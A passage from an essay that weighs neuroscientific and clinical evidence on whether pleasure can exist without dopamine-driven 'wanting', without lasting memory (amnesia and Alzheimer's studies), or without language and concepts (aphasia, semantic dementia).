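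Choosing a bottle is less direct evidence of 'liking' than a facial reaction. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms*, a review of rodent models of Parkinson's disease, found no clear pattern among studies that measured preference for sugar after dopamine lesions. Some experimenters deprived their animals of food and water beforehand, and some offered the sugar for one hour instead of a full day, so differences in motivation may have affected the results. The rat experiments therefore provide the better measure of 'liking', but the mice had a more complete loss of dopamine, and no single experiment described here has both.

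The mice also show that losing dopamine is not quite the same as losing motivation. Caffeine can get them moving without restoring their dopamine. In *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice*, mice given caffeine before testing went to the place where they had previously received morphine. In *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), mice on caffeine and without dopamine learned which arm of a maze held food, and they showed this on a later day, after L-dopa had restored their dopamine. So a mouse without dopamine can learn where rewards are and, given caffeine, go to them. The starving rats are a better example of lost 'wanting', but even they may still have been drawn to rewards, though too weakly to act.

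### 'Wanting' without 'liking'

If dopamine produces 'wanting' and not 'liking', extra dopamine should make an animal want sugar more without making it like sugar more. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, tested this in mice with a mutation that left them about 10% of the usual amount of the protein that clears released dopamine. This raised the dopamine between their neurons to about 70% above normal. The mutants ate and drank more than normal mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and needed fewer trials to learn the task. But the mutants showed no more 'liking' than normal mice when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths.

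Electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus have a similar effect. Rats worked to turn on a current that made them hungry. Berridge recounts that this puzzled researchers in the 1960s, because many psychologists then thought hunger was unpleasant and reward was relief from it, so the current should have been a punishment. In Berridge and Valenstein's 1991 experiment, mentioned earlier, sugar produced no more 'liking' reactions with the current on than with it off, and if anything more signs of disgust. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the current made food taste better. Berridge thinks it made food and other rewards more attractive, which is why the same electrode could make a rat eat, drink or mate, depending on what was available.

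'Wanting' can even occur without conscious desire. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for cocaine or another for salt water. The cocaine dose was too low to cause pleasure or a detectable change in the heart. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

In all of these results, 'wanting' is present without the extra pleasure, so they do not show that pleasure can exist without 'wanting'. They do undermine the common practice of inferring pleasure from effort, appetite or repeated choice. All three can increase while 'liking' stays the same, so none of them is good evidence that an animal or a person is enjoying something.

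### Electrodes in human brains

From the 1950s on, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans and let some of them stimulate themselves. The most famous patient, known as B-19, was a young man whose homosexuality Heath was trying to change, which is one reason the work is now notorious. In one three-hour session, B-19 pressed his button well over a thousand times, and he protested when the staff took it away. Heath thought he had found a source of intense pleasure.

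Berridge thinks such electrodes may have produced mainly urges and little pleasure. Some patients suddenly wanted sex or a drink when the current came on. Heath's own account in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) partly supports this view. A man with narcolepsy said that one button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he pressed it frantically to try to reach one but never could. A man with epilepsy most often pressed a button that almost brought back a memory, though he found this frustrating and said that a different button felt better.

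The second man is the clearer case, because the button he pressed most was not the one he enjoyed most. The first man said that the current felt good, and it would be strange to dismiss his report just because he also wanted something more. Patients may also have said what they thought an enthusiastic doctor hoped to hear. The reports show that rapid pressing is a poor measure of pleasure, but they don't show that the patients felt none.

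Berridge mentions two more recent patients who had electrodes implanted as a treatment and suddenly acquired new enthusiasms. When doctors first switched on an electrode in one woman's subthalamic nucleus, which connects to dopamine systems, she couldn't stop talking. With further stimulation, her doctors reported, she "was in love with two neurologists" and tried to kiss people. A man with an electrode in his accumbens said that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after the operation. In both cases, stimulation seems to have produced a general motivation that the patient then directed at a particular target, though we can't tell from these anecdotes how either patient felt.

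### People who have lost motivation

Unlike the starving rats, people with low dopamine can report how something feels. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients become apathetic. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients with little interest in food or other rewards still gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. In other studies, lowering people's dopamine activity reduced how much they said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them.

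This is the most direct evidence that felt pleasure, and not just a facial reaction, can survive a loss of 'wanting', because people can say what they feel. But the loss in people is less complete than in the rats. Parkinson's disease usually damages the accumbens less than the parts of the striatum that control movement, and a safe dose of a drug blocks only some of a person's dopamine receptors. The case for felt pleasure without 'wanting' therefore also depends on the rats, which lost almost all their dopamine but could not report what they felt.

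Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of subcortical structures that includes the striatum and the pallidum, can cause a more severe loss of drive. Some patients sit for hours doing nothing unless someone prompts them. In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 such patients with damage on both sides to squeeze a handgrip. The patients squeezed harder when told to, but unlike healthy people, they did not squeeze harder when they could earn more money by doing so. Their palms still sweated more for larger sums, so they apparently reacted to the money without being motivated to work for it.

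Sweating is a sign of arousal, though, which threats can also cause, so this isn't strong evidence that the patients felt pleasure. Two related studies concern only motivation. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a profoundly apathetic patient who was insensitive to rewards in eye-movement tests until treated with a dopamine drug. *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2017) reports that people with damage to the pallidum and the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain, responded less to rewards but were deterred by effort to a normal degree. The patient mentioned earlier with damage to both pallidums seemed to lose pleasure itself, so we can't assume that someone with a similar injury has lost only motivation.

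A person with depression who says that nothing is fun any more may be unable to enjoy things or unable to look forward to them. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these problems by asking 52 depressed patients and 51 healthy people to rate snacks such as cookies and raisins, first from pictures and then as they saw, smelled, touched and tasted the real food.

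At the picture stage, the two groups expected to like the snacks about equally, but the patients wanted them about 5 points less on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap in wanting disappeared once the food was in front of them. Patients liked the real food slightly more than healthy people, by 2.9 points on a scale from -100 to 100 (95% confidence interval from 2.1 points less to 7.8 points more). About 6 points separate "neutral" from "like slightly", so the patients are unlikely to have lost much of their pleasure in eating.

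The evidence that the patients wanted the food less is weaker than the evidence that they liked it normally. The difference in wanting barely reached significance (p = 0.046), and the data were only about twice as likely if patients want snacks less than healthy people do as if there were no such difference. The patients still wanted the snacks to some extent, and their ratings measured conscious wanting, which can differ from 'wanting'.

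A stronger result came from a common questionnaire on the capacity for pleasure. People whose answers suggested more severe anhedonia wanted the food less in advance. A loss of pleasure would predict that they would also like it less on contact, but they did not. Since the questionnaire asks people to recall or imagine pleasant situations, it may partly measure how well they can do that. *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, an experiment on physical effort, also suggests a problem with motivation in depression. Depressed patients exerted more force when they were emotionally aroused, but not when they could earn more money, even though they felt that they were trying harder.

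### Does dopamine ever affect pleasure?

The best evidence that dopamine affects pleasure comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 volunteers a different pill in each of three sessions: L-dopa, which raises dopamine; risperidone, which blocks some of its receptors; or a placebo. The volunteers then rated their pleasure as they listened to songs. Compared with the placebo, L-dopa increased both their pleasure and how much they would pay for the songs, while risperidone reduced both.

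One reply is that music is unusual because much of its pleasure comes from anticipation. A listener enjoys the chorus more after waiting for it. Dopamine could therefore increase pleasure in a song indirectly, by making people more eager for what comes next, and it might have no such effect on a sip of milkshake. Risperidone's effect might also come from its action on serotonin receptors or from the drowsiness it causes, but neither would explain why L-dopa had the opposite effect.

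A second reply is that people who are more engaged by a song may simply give it a higher pleasure rating. This is possible, but if 'wanting' can raise pleasure ratings, then ratings don't measure pleasure alone, and the normal milkshake ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The first reply seems to me a better explanation of the music study, but a firmer conclusion would require giving the same drugs to the same people and comparing music with simple tastes.

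Drugs such as amphetamine are another difficulty because they raise dopamine and can cause euphoria. Berridge and Robinson discuss them among the phenomena that might not fit their account. However, these drugs also affect other chemical systems, and reducing dopamine activity doesn't reliably reduce the pleasure they cause. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, cites studies in which people whose dopamine was blocked or depleted wanted cocaine or heroin less but reported liking it as much as before.

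Rolls accepts that interfering with dopamine can separate wanting from liking, but he disputes what this reveals about a normal brain, in which he thinks wanting works by changing liking. Food tastes good to hungry people. As they eat their fill of one food, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex falls, and their ratings of the food's pleasantness drop to zero or slightly below. If someone then offers them a different food, they find it pleasant and eat more. On this view, hunger motivates people to eat by making food rewarding, and wanting and liking separate mostly because of drugs, electrodes and addiction.

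Berridge agrees that hunger makes food more pleasant. He and Rolls disagree partly over words, because Rolls counts hunger itself as wanting, while Berridge uses 'wanting' for the pull of food and its cues, which hunger helps to create. Even if Rolls is right about the normal case, abnormal cases can still show what is possible. Studying a rat with almost no dopamine in its striatum won't explain normal eating, but it is a good way to test whether 'liking' needs dopamine. Rolls's evidence does raise a different possibility, that some pleasures depend on bodily needs. Destroying an animal's dopamine does not test this, since a starving rat without dopamine still needs food.

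Other researchers doubt that dopamine produces 'wanting' in Berridge's sense. *Putting desire on a budget* reports that changing an animal's dopamine alters how much work it will do for the food it prefers, but not which food it prefers when food is freely available. If dopamine mainly governs effort, the starving rats may have lost their ability to spend energy on food more than their attraction to it. That would make them weaker evidence about 'wanting', but give no reason to think they had lost any pleasure.

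### Is pleasure a kind of desire?

Eating chocolate, lying in the sun and having a back rub feel different, and it is hard to find one feeling that they share. Desire theorists say that they are all pleasures because the person wants to be having them. In *The Reduction of Sensory Pleasure to Desire* (2007), Heathwood makes the attitudinal account mentioned earlier more exact by requiring that the person desire the sensation for its own sake and while it is occurring. On this view, someone who unexpectedly smells a rose can enjoy it without having wanted to smell it beforehand, because the desire can begin with the smell.

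The dopamine experiments don't refute the theory that pleasure consists in wanting. To do so, they would have to show that the starving rats enjoy sugar without wanting it. The rats' 'liking' reactions may not be felt, and even if the rats do feel pleasure, the experiments don't show that they lack the desire that Heathwood has in mind.

'Wanting' is often directed at a reward the animal does not yet have, while the desire in Heathwood's theory is for a sensation that is already happening. An apathetic man with Parkinson's disease might never think of getting a milkshake, and might not cross the room for one, but still enjoy the taste when a nurse hands it to him. He has lost much of his 'wanting', but if he prefers having the taste to not having it, for its own sake, he has the desire that the theory requires.

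Berridge and colleagues also distinguish 'wanting' from ordinary desire, which involves explicit goals and expectations and depends more on the cortex. Dopamine-driven 'wanting' can exist without ordinary desire, as when a smoker who has decided to quit still 'wants' a cigarette, and these experiments don't rule out ordinary desire without 'wanting'. The kind of desire in Heathwood's theory need not involve explicit goals either. If babies enjoy milk, his theory requires only that they have some favorable attitude to its taste, not a plan to get more.

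A critic could object that desires normally dispose us to act, so it seems odd to say that a rat desires the taste of sugar if it would do nothing to keep the sugar in its mouth. Desire theorists can answer that the rat has the disposition but the loss of dopamine blocks it, much as paralysis can prevent someone from reaching for a glass he wants. They could also deny that every desire involves a disposition to act. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that care deeply about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. Both answers protect the theory, but they make it hard to say how we would recognize an animal that lacked the relevant desire.

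'Wanting' without 'liking' doesn't refute Heathwood's theory either. The theory implies that any sensation someone desires for its own sake, while having it, is a pleasure. Heath's narcoleptic patient desperately wanted to keep pressing the button, but his goal was an orgasm, which never came, and he may have valued the current only as a way to reach it. The cocaine users who chose the low dose felt nothing from it, so they had no sensation to desire.

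A counterexample would be a person who sincerely called a taste pleasant but, while tasting it, didn't care at all whether it continued. None of the patients discussed here fits that description. Apathetic patients who rate milkshakes normally come closest, and researchers could ask them whether they would mind if the taste stopped, as well as how good the milkshake is.

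## Can there be pleasure without lasting memory?

People with severe amnesia can laugh at a comedy and remember almost nothing about it ten minutes later. In experiments at the University of Iowa, these patients stayed happy for a while after they had forgotten most of what happened in the films that cheered them up. This is good evidence that people can feel pleasure without a lasting memory of its cause. But the patients keep other kinds of memory, including the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds, so their happiness doesn't show that pleasure could exist without any memory.

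### What dense amnesia removes

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical patient with damaged memory, ate some chocolate this morning. With event memory, she could recall eating it. Her general knowledge can include the fact that chocolate comes from cocoa beans, even if she has forgotten when she learned it. Habit learning can make her quicker at opening the box, or lead her to prefer one brand, without her remembering earlier boxes. Working memory holds information for a few seconds, such as a phone number she is about to dial. According to The Week's *What it's like to live with amnesia*, this information fades within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it or stores it more permanently.

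Dense amnesia mainly removes the ability to form new memories of events. That ability depends on the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. In 1953 surgeons removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of each hippocampus, from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known as H.M., became the most famous patient with dense amnesia. He could not remember the caregivers who came to him several times a day (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*).

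The other kinds of memory mostly survive. McCormick and colleagues report that people with hippocampal damage still know facts about their lives, such as their home address and the name of their school, though they have trouble picturing the future. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, reports that these patients can still learn skills and learn which experiences are good or bad for them. They can also follow a conversation, which requires working memory.

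Many patients also keep some memory of events from before their injury. In *Emotional Autobiographical Memories in Amnesic Patients with Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, eight patients with hippocampal damage recalled emotional events from their lives much as healthy people did. McCormick and colleagues think the damage also impairs vivid memories of the distant past, but that patients keep the gist.

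Happiness in a patient with dense amnesia is evidence that someone can feel pleasure without forming a lasting memory of what is happening. It doesn't show whether someone could feel pleasure without working memory, or without general knowledge, which people with semantic dementia gradually lose.

### The Iowa film experiment

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (2010), Feinstein, Duff and Tranel studied five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides to find out whether an emotion can continue after someone forgets what caused it. Beadle, Tranel and colleagues report test scores for three patients from the same group in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* (2013). On scales where the population average is 100, the three patients' IQs averaged 92, not far below normal, but their memory scores averaged only 64.

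The patients watched about 20 minutes each of sad and happy film clips, on separate days. According to Scientific American, the sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Five to ten minutes after the films ended, the experimenters tested what the patients could recall and which pictures they recognized. According to NEJM Clinician, the patients rated their feelings half an hour before the films, within five minutes of the end, 10 to 20 minutes after the end, and 20 to 30 minutes after it. Five healthy people went through the same procedure.

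The patients laughed at the happy films. They later recalled an average of about 4 details, compared with about 35 in the healthy group, but they kept reporting raised happiness after most of the memory had gone, and it lasted about as long as it did in the healthy people. Feinstein and colleagues give no memory score for the happy films for one of the five patients, so this result appears to come from only four people. With groups this small, "about as long" means only that the experimenters found no clear difference.

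The sad films had a longer effect. The patients recalled about 5 details, compared with 29 in the healthy group, but they stayed sad for longer. According to the university's press release (Medical Xpress, 2010), two patients' sadness did not fade at all during the session. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes a woman known as Am1, who cried for several minutes at the sad clips. Afterwards she could recall no details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

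Another patient, Am2, had an explanation for the difference. When she felt happy for no apparent reason, she told the researchers, "You just kind of accept them. You don't worry about why." When she felt sad, she had to find out why, and the feeling didn't go away. Feinstein suggests that patients stay sad because they don't know what caused the feeling and so can't deal with it. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, told National Geographic that the experimenters could easily have tested this by giving people a reason for their sadness, and was disappointed that they hadn't. If Feinstein is right, amnesia can prolong an unpleasant feeling but has little effect on how long a pleasant one lasts.

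The patients' laughter is some evidence that pleasure doesn't require lasting memory, because they were amused by scenes their brains would not store. Their later ratings suggest that the enjoyment didn't end when the memories faded, since their happiness continued when they remembered little of the films. But they had not forgotten everything, and a few remembered jokes might be enough to keep someone cheerful. Am1 is the clearest case of an emotion lasting with no recall at all, but the emotion was sadness.

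A lingering good mood could be called a memory in a loose sense, because the films changed the patients' brains and the change lasted. But the mood carries no information about the films that the patients can use. It is like a heart that keeps pounding for minutes after a sprint, which we wouldn't ordinarily call a memory of the sprint.

### Alzheimer's disease and Korsakoff syndrome

Alzheimer's disease damages the hippocampus early. *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) therefore repeated the experiment with 17 patients who probably had the disease and 17 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Everyone rated their feelings before the films and three times afterwards. The patients remembered very little of either set of films.

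After the happy films, the patients still reported feeling happy for some time, according to the magazine Discover. After the sad ones, they reported heightened sadness for more than 30 minutes. Four patients could recall nothing about the sad films, yet all four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad at 30 minutes. So the evidence is again weaker for happiness than for sadness, although both outlasted the patients' memory of the films. The patients were also at an early stage of the disease. *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, a summary by the Danish dementia centre Videnscenter for Demens, classes ten as having very mild dementia and seven as having mild dementia.

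A follow-up study, *Dissociable contributions of amygdala and hippocampus to emotion and memory* (Guzmán-Vélez, Warren and colleagues, 2016), scanned the brains of 12 patients and 12 healthy people who had watched such films. People with a smaller hippocampus remembered less. How long their emotions lasted was related to the amygdala rather than the hippocampus. People with a larger amygdala tended to stay happy for longer and sad for less time. Correlations in 24 people are unreliable, but we would expect this pattern if the brain sustains a mood and stores an event in different ways.

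The largest study of amnesia and mood described here involved people with Korsakoff syndrome, memory damage caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. In *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* (2018), 20 patients and 20 healthy people listened to four short stories, each written to arouse anger, fear, sadness or happiness. Half an hour later, the patients could recall little of the stories, but their emotions did not differ from the healthy people's. Patients who remembered more did not feel stronger emotions, which suggests that memories of the stories were not sustaining the emotions, though a study of this size could easily miss a weak relationship.

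Music can also cause emotions that last in people with poor memory. In *Hooked on a Feeling*, Reschke-Hernandez, Belfi and colleagues (2020) played 20 people with Alzheimer's disease 4.5 minutes of sad music and 4.5 minutes of happy music that they had chosen themselves. They remembered the music less well than 19 healthy people did, but the emotions lasted for up to 20 minutes in both groups. This is weaker evidence that pleasure is independent of memory in general, because part of the pleasure of a favorite song comes from having heard it before, and people with early Alzheimer's disease may still recognize songs from their youth.

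The patient AC had a more extensive memory loss. According to *Amnesia and emotion*, he could not remember any particular occasion when he had been angry, before or after his amnesia began. His emotions in a laboratory test were mostly normal, except that he reported clearly positive feelings after the procedure meant to make him sad. His case suggests that a person can have positive feelings with very little access to memories of events from any part of their life. His loss was not complete, though, because three weeks later he could still retrieve a good deal of information when the researchers gave him cues.

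### When pleasure changes without event memory

Simple ratings can miss a partial loss of pleasure, so a more demanding test is whether a patient's pleasure rises and falls in the same circumstances as other people's.

Eating provides a test of whether pleasure requires lasting memory. Memory affects how much people eat, since someone who remembers finishing lunch usually refuses another. In 1998, Paul Rozin and colleagues reported that two severely amnesic patients, when offered a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first, ate it and then usually started on a third. This may be because the patients lacked sensory-specific satiety, the normal loss of pleasure in a food as one eats it while other foods stay appealing.

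Higgs and colleagues tested this explanation in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Is Intact in Amnesics Who Eat Multiple Meals* (2008). They asked amnesic patients to rate several foods, gave them one of the foods to eat, and then asked for ratings again. The patients could not remember having eaten, but the food they had eaten became less pleasant to them compared with the others, as it does for healthy people. So they weren't calling every food nice out of politeness, and they could not have worked out the change from memory. Their enjoyment of food still responded to meals, and they ate again because they didn't know that they had already eaten.

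Amnesic patients can also come to like new things. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome Patients Acquire Affective Reactions?*, played unfamiliar Korean melodies to people with Korsakoff syndrome. Like healthy people, the patients tended to prefer melodies they had heard before, although they were much worse at recognizing them. In a second experiment, the patients saw photographs of two men and heard stories that made one sound good and the other bad. Almost three weeks later, they remembered almost nothing of the stories but still tended to prefer the man described as good.

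Preferring one melody to another is only modest evidence of pleasure, since a person can choose the better of two tunes without enjoying either. The experiment is more informative about memory, because the patients' brains must have stored something about the old melodies for minutes or days to find them more appealing than the new ones. Patients who tired of a food must also have stored something about it, although that trace may last only as long as a meal. These results separate pleasure from event memory, but they also show that patients with dense amnesia are far from having no memory. This is a reason to be cautious about treating any patient discussed so far as evidence that pleasure can exist in a mind that retains nothing.

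### Can amnesic patients report how they feel?

H.M. seemed to have trouble reporting how his own body felt. Hebben and colleagues (1985) found that his hunger ratings were much the same before and after a meal, and that he didn't call even intense heat on his skin painful. If this were typical of people with amnesia, their ratings of happiness would be hard to trust.

H.M.'s reports were probably poor because he had lost most of his amygdala, as Hebben and colleagues suspected. His surgeons had removed most of it on both sides, along with much of the hippocampus. The Iowa patients had narrower damage. Beadle and colleagues found no structural damage to the amygdala in the two patients whose brains they could examine by MRI. The study of emotional memories from patients' own lives also included two people who had lost both the amygdala and the hippocampus. They recalled a smaller proportion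 of unpleasant events than other people did, unlike the patients with hippocampal damage alone. So H.M.'s poor reports are a reason to distrust what he said about his feelings, but a weaker reason to distrust what patients who still have an amygdala say about theirs.

The Iowa patients may also have reported the feelings they thought the experimenters wanted. Someone who has just laughed at a comedy knows what answer is expected and might still give it 20 minutes later, but a patient who can't recall the film has less to guess from. Beadle and colleagues also tried to arouse empathy in three patients from the group, who, unlike healthy people, reported no increase in it. Patients who were just giving the expected answers would probably have reported an increase. Because of the same result, we can't assume that all of these patients' emotions are normal. Feeling for another person may require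 keeping track of who they are and what has happened to them, and the hippocampus seems to help with that even while the events are going on.

Hippocampal damage may affect mood in other ways. One of the three patients was mildly depressed, and there are some signs that such damage makes people more anxious. An anxious person might stay sad for longer after a sad film, which could also explain why sadness lasted longer than happiness. Anxiety would not explain why the patients felt happy after a comedy.

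All of these patients could talk, and most of the evidence is what they said. So although they had lost event memory, they still had language, concepts and enough working memory to understand a question and choose a number on a scale.

### How much must a mind retain to feel pleasure?

The Iowa patients could still say they were happy after forgetting most of the films. This is some evidence against the claim, which O'Reilly finds in Plato, that people without memory could not believe they were enjoying themselves. But the patients could still retain things from moment to moment, which Plato's "memory" also includes.

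Clive Wearing, an English musician, developed encephalitis in 1985 and afterwards forgot most things within seconds. He repeatedly wrote in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and later crossed each entry out. His life was often miserable, but he could still play and conduct music, and he greeted his wife with delight whenever she came into the room, even if she had left only minutes earlier. His case suggests that a few seconds of retention are enough for intense pleasure. He still had working memory, since he could follow a piece of music and finish a sentence, so his case doesn't show that pleasure can exist without it.

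Nobody seems to have described a patient who had lost all working memory but could still respond to anything. JB, the patient mentioned earlier, had lost short-term memory only for spoken words. Someone with a more general loss might lose track of a question about pleasure before the speaker finished asking it, so we would learn little about how she felt from her failure to answer.

Some pleasures clearly require remembering something for a few seconds. To enjoy a joke, a person has to remember the setup when the punchline comes, and to enjoy a melody, she has to relate each note to the ones before it. The taste of sugar doesn't have parts that must be related over time in this way. If any pleasure can exist without working memory, a simple taste or a feeling of warmth is a more likely example than the enjoyment of a film.

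Even a simple pleasure may need to last for some minimum time before anyone can feel it. In the 1960s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet applied weak electrical pulses to the exposed cortex of awake surgical patients, in a region that processes touch. He found that the pulses had to continue for about half a second before the patients felt anything. Researchers still dispute how to interpret this result, which concerned touch rather than pleasure. But even if pleasure also requires some fraction of a second of continuous brain activity, it wouldn't follow that pleasure requires memory. A process can take time without storing its earlier stages, as when a guitar string vibrates many times to produce a note.

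Some philosophers think that experience requires awareness of the immediate past as well as duration. Edmund Husserl argued that when we hear a melody, we are still aware of the note that has just ended, as something just past. He called this retention, and distinguished it from recollection, in which we bring back something that has left our awareness. If every experience has this structure, a pleasure without retention would not be felt, and pleasure would need memory in this minimal sense. People with dense amnesia could lose all recollection of the past hour and still have retention, so their cases are not evidence for or against this view.

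Whether pleasure can exist without lasting memory may be impossible to test. If a drug erased every trace of a sweet taste within a hundredth of a second, someone who had taken it would deny having tasted anything, whether she had felt a brief pleasure and forgotten it or had never felt one. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that over such short intervals there is no real difference between these two possibilities. Someone who thinks a feeling can exist without leaving any trace will disagree, but could not cite anything the drug taker said or did as evidence.

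## Can there be pleasure without language and concepts?

Losing language doesn't seem to end pleasure. Many people who lose language after a stroke become depressed, but many others do not. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for amnesia, because most studies of mood leave out the people whose language is worst. The evidence for concepts is weaker still, since even patients who have lost a great many concepts usually have some left. But both sides of the main dispute about concepts and emotion can accept that someone could enjoy warmth or sweetness without concepts. They disagree mostly about emotions such as joy and pride.

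### Speech, language and concepts

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many patients communicate by moving their eyes. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 such patients, in which 72% said they were happy. However, only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. The most miserable patients may also have been less likely to answer. Still, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that these patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume. So happiness doesn't require speech, but these patients still had language and used it to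 answer the survey.

Aphasia is a loss of language itself, often after a stroke. It can affect reading and writing as well as speaking and understanding speech. In global aphasia, the most severe form, a person can use and understand almost no language, but she may still know a great deal. If someone hands her a lemon, she can't name it, but she may know that it is sour and belongs in the kitchen.

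People with semantic dementia gradually lose that knowledge too. The disease usually begins in the front part of the left temporal lobe. Someone with advanced semantic dementia may have no idea what a lemon is, whether she hears the word or holds the fruit.

### What survives the loss of language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that much of thought survives aphasia. Some people with severe damage to both vocabulary and grammar can still do arithmetic, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. In healthy people, the brain regions that respond to language are largely inactive during these tasks. Some deaf children spend years with almost no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Some of their reasoning develops late, but they can still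 learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect.

These studies tested thinking rather than pleasure, but they weaken one argument that pleasure needs language. The argument is that enjoying soup involves judging that it is good, and that judging requires words. If a person without words can do a sum or notice that someone else is mistaken, she can presumably also judge that her soup is good.

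Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, disputes that language plays so small a part in thought, arguing that it creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. If he is right, a person with aphasia might lose the pleasure of composing a poem in her head, but it isn't clear why she would also stop enjoying the taste of food.

A few people have described aphasia after recovering from it. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor lost most of her language in 1996, when she had a stroke in the left side of her brain. In *My Stroke of Insight* (2008), she recalled feeling peaceful and even euphoric when her inner speech stopped. This is a rare report of felt pleasure during a loss of language. But she wrote it years later, after regaining language, and the stroke had also disturbed other functions, including her sense of where her body ended.

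Helen Keller's case is more relevant to whether the capacity for pleasure needs language to develop. She lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months and had very little language until she was almost seven. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she wrote that she felt anger, satisfaction and desire in those years, but neither hope nor joy. If her memory was accurate, she had some pleasures before she had much language. However, she had learned a few words before her illness and used homemade signs with her family.

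### Mood in people with severe aphasia

Most people with severe aphasia can't describe their feelings, so researchers often rely on observers. In the ten-item hospital version of the Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire, a nurse or carer rates how often in the past week the patient behaved in ways that suggest low mood. People with milder aphasia can rate their own mood with the help of pictures. *Communication and Low Mood (CALM)*, a trial of therapy for low mood in aphasia, used both methods to select patients, but reports that it may still have included too few people with severe aphasia.

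*A systematic review of mood and depression measures* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2022) examined 19 studies of 25 measures. It could not recommend any self-report measure for people with severe cognitive and communication impairments, because the studies had excluded these people. Two observer scales did better, but the evidence for them came from a study of 25 people with aphasia, only five of whom had a severe or very severe form.

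Estimates of how many people with aphasia become depressed vary widely. *Reducing the psychosocial impact of aphasia on mood and quality of life* puts the figure at 62% to 70%, compared with about 31% after strokes in general. In *Depression in Hospitalised Aphasic Stroke Patients*, Lim and Chan (2026) reviewed the records of 236 patients with aphasia in Singapore and found that a psychiatrist had diagnosed a mood disorder in only 27 of them (11.4%).

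The psychiatrist may have missed some cases, but Lim and Chan suspect that earlier studies mistook apathy for depression. This difference matters for pleasure because apathetic people with Parkinson's disease can lose interest in getting a milkshake and still enjoy drinking it. Observer scales can't settle the matter. At the best cut-off scores, the two most accurate scales in Singapore identified only 60% and 56% of the patients with a diagnosis, even though the psychiatrist had considered the screening results when diagnosing them.

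Even by the highest estimate, about three in ten people with aphasia are not depressed. Those who are depressed have obvious reasons to be, since aphasia can make people lose their jobs and friendships. Their distress is some evidence that unpleasant feelings, at least, can persist without much language.

None of these figures measures enjoyment directly. Boxrud, Siegle and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia*, came closer by developing picture-based ratings with 15 people whose aphasia ranged from mild to severe. The positive feelings the ratings cover are determination, pride and interest. Fourteen of the 15 said each was relevant to their experience of depression, presumably because they felt it less when depressed. But pride and determination are not simple pleasures. Researchers could test for simpler ones by giving people with global aphasia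 sweet and bitter drinks and filming their faces, as experimenters have done with newborns.

### Sorting faces without emotion concepts

Semantic dementia is a better test of whether pleasure needs concepts. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, studied three patients who had lost much of their knowledge of what words mean but had no general problem with reasoning or vision. Each patient received photographs of people scowling, pouting, smiling, wrinkling their noses, widening their eyes or looking neutral, and sorted them into whatever groups seemed meaningful. They could do this without naming any emotions.

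The patients made three or four piles, while 42 of the 44 healthy older people who did the same task made at least six. One man called his piles "happy", "nothing" and "rough", and a woman called hers "funny/happy", "regular", "not up" and "really not up at all". The patients often mixed up the negative expressions. For between 36% and 47% of the photographs, they put a face showing one negative expression in a pile made up mostly of another, compared with 22% for healthy people. Yet they never put a smiling face in a mostly negative pile, and they rarely put a negative face in a mostly smiling one.

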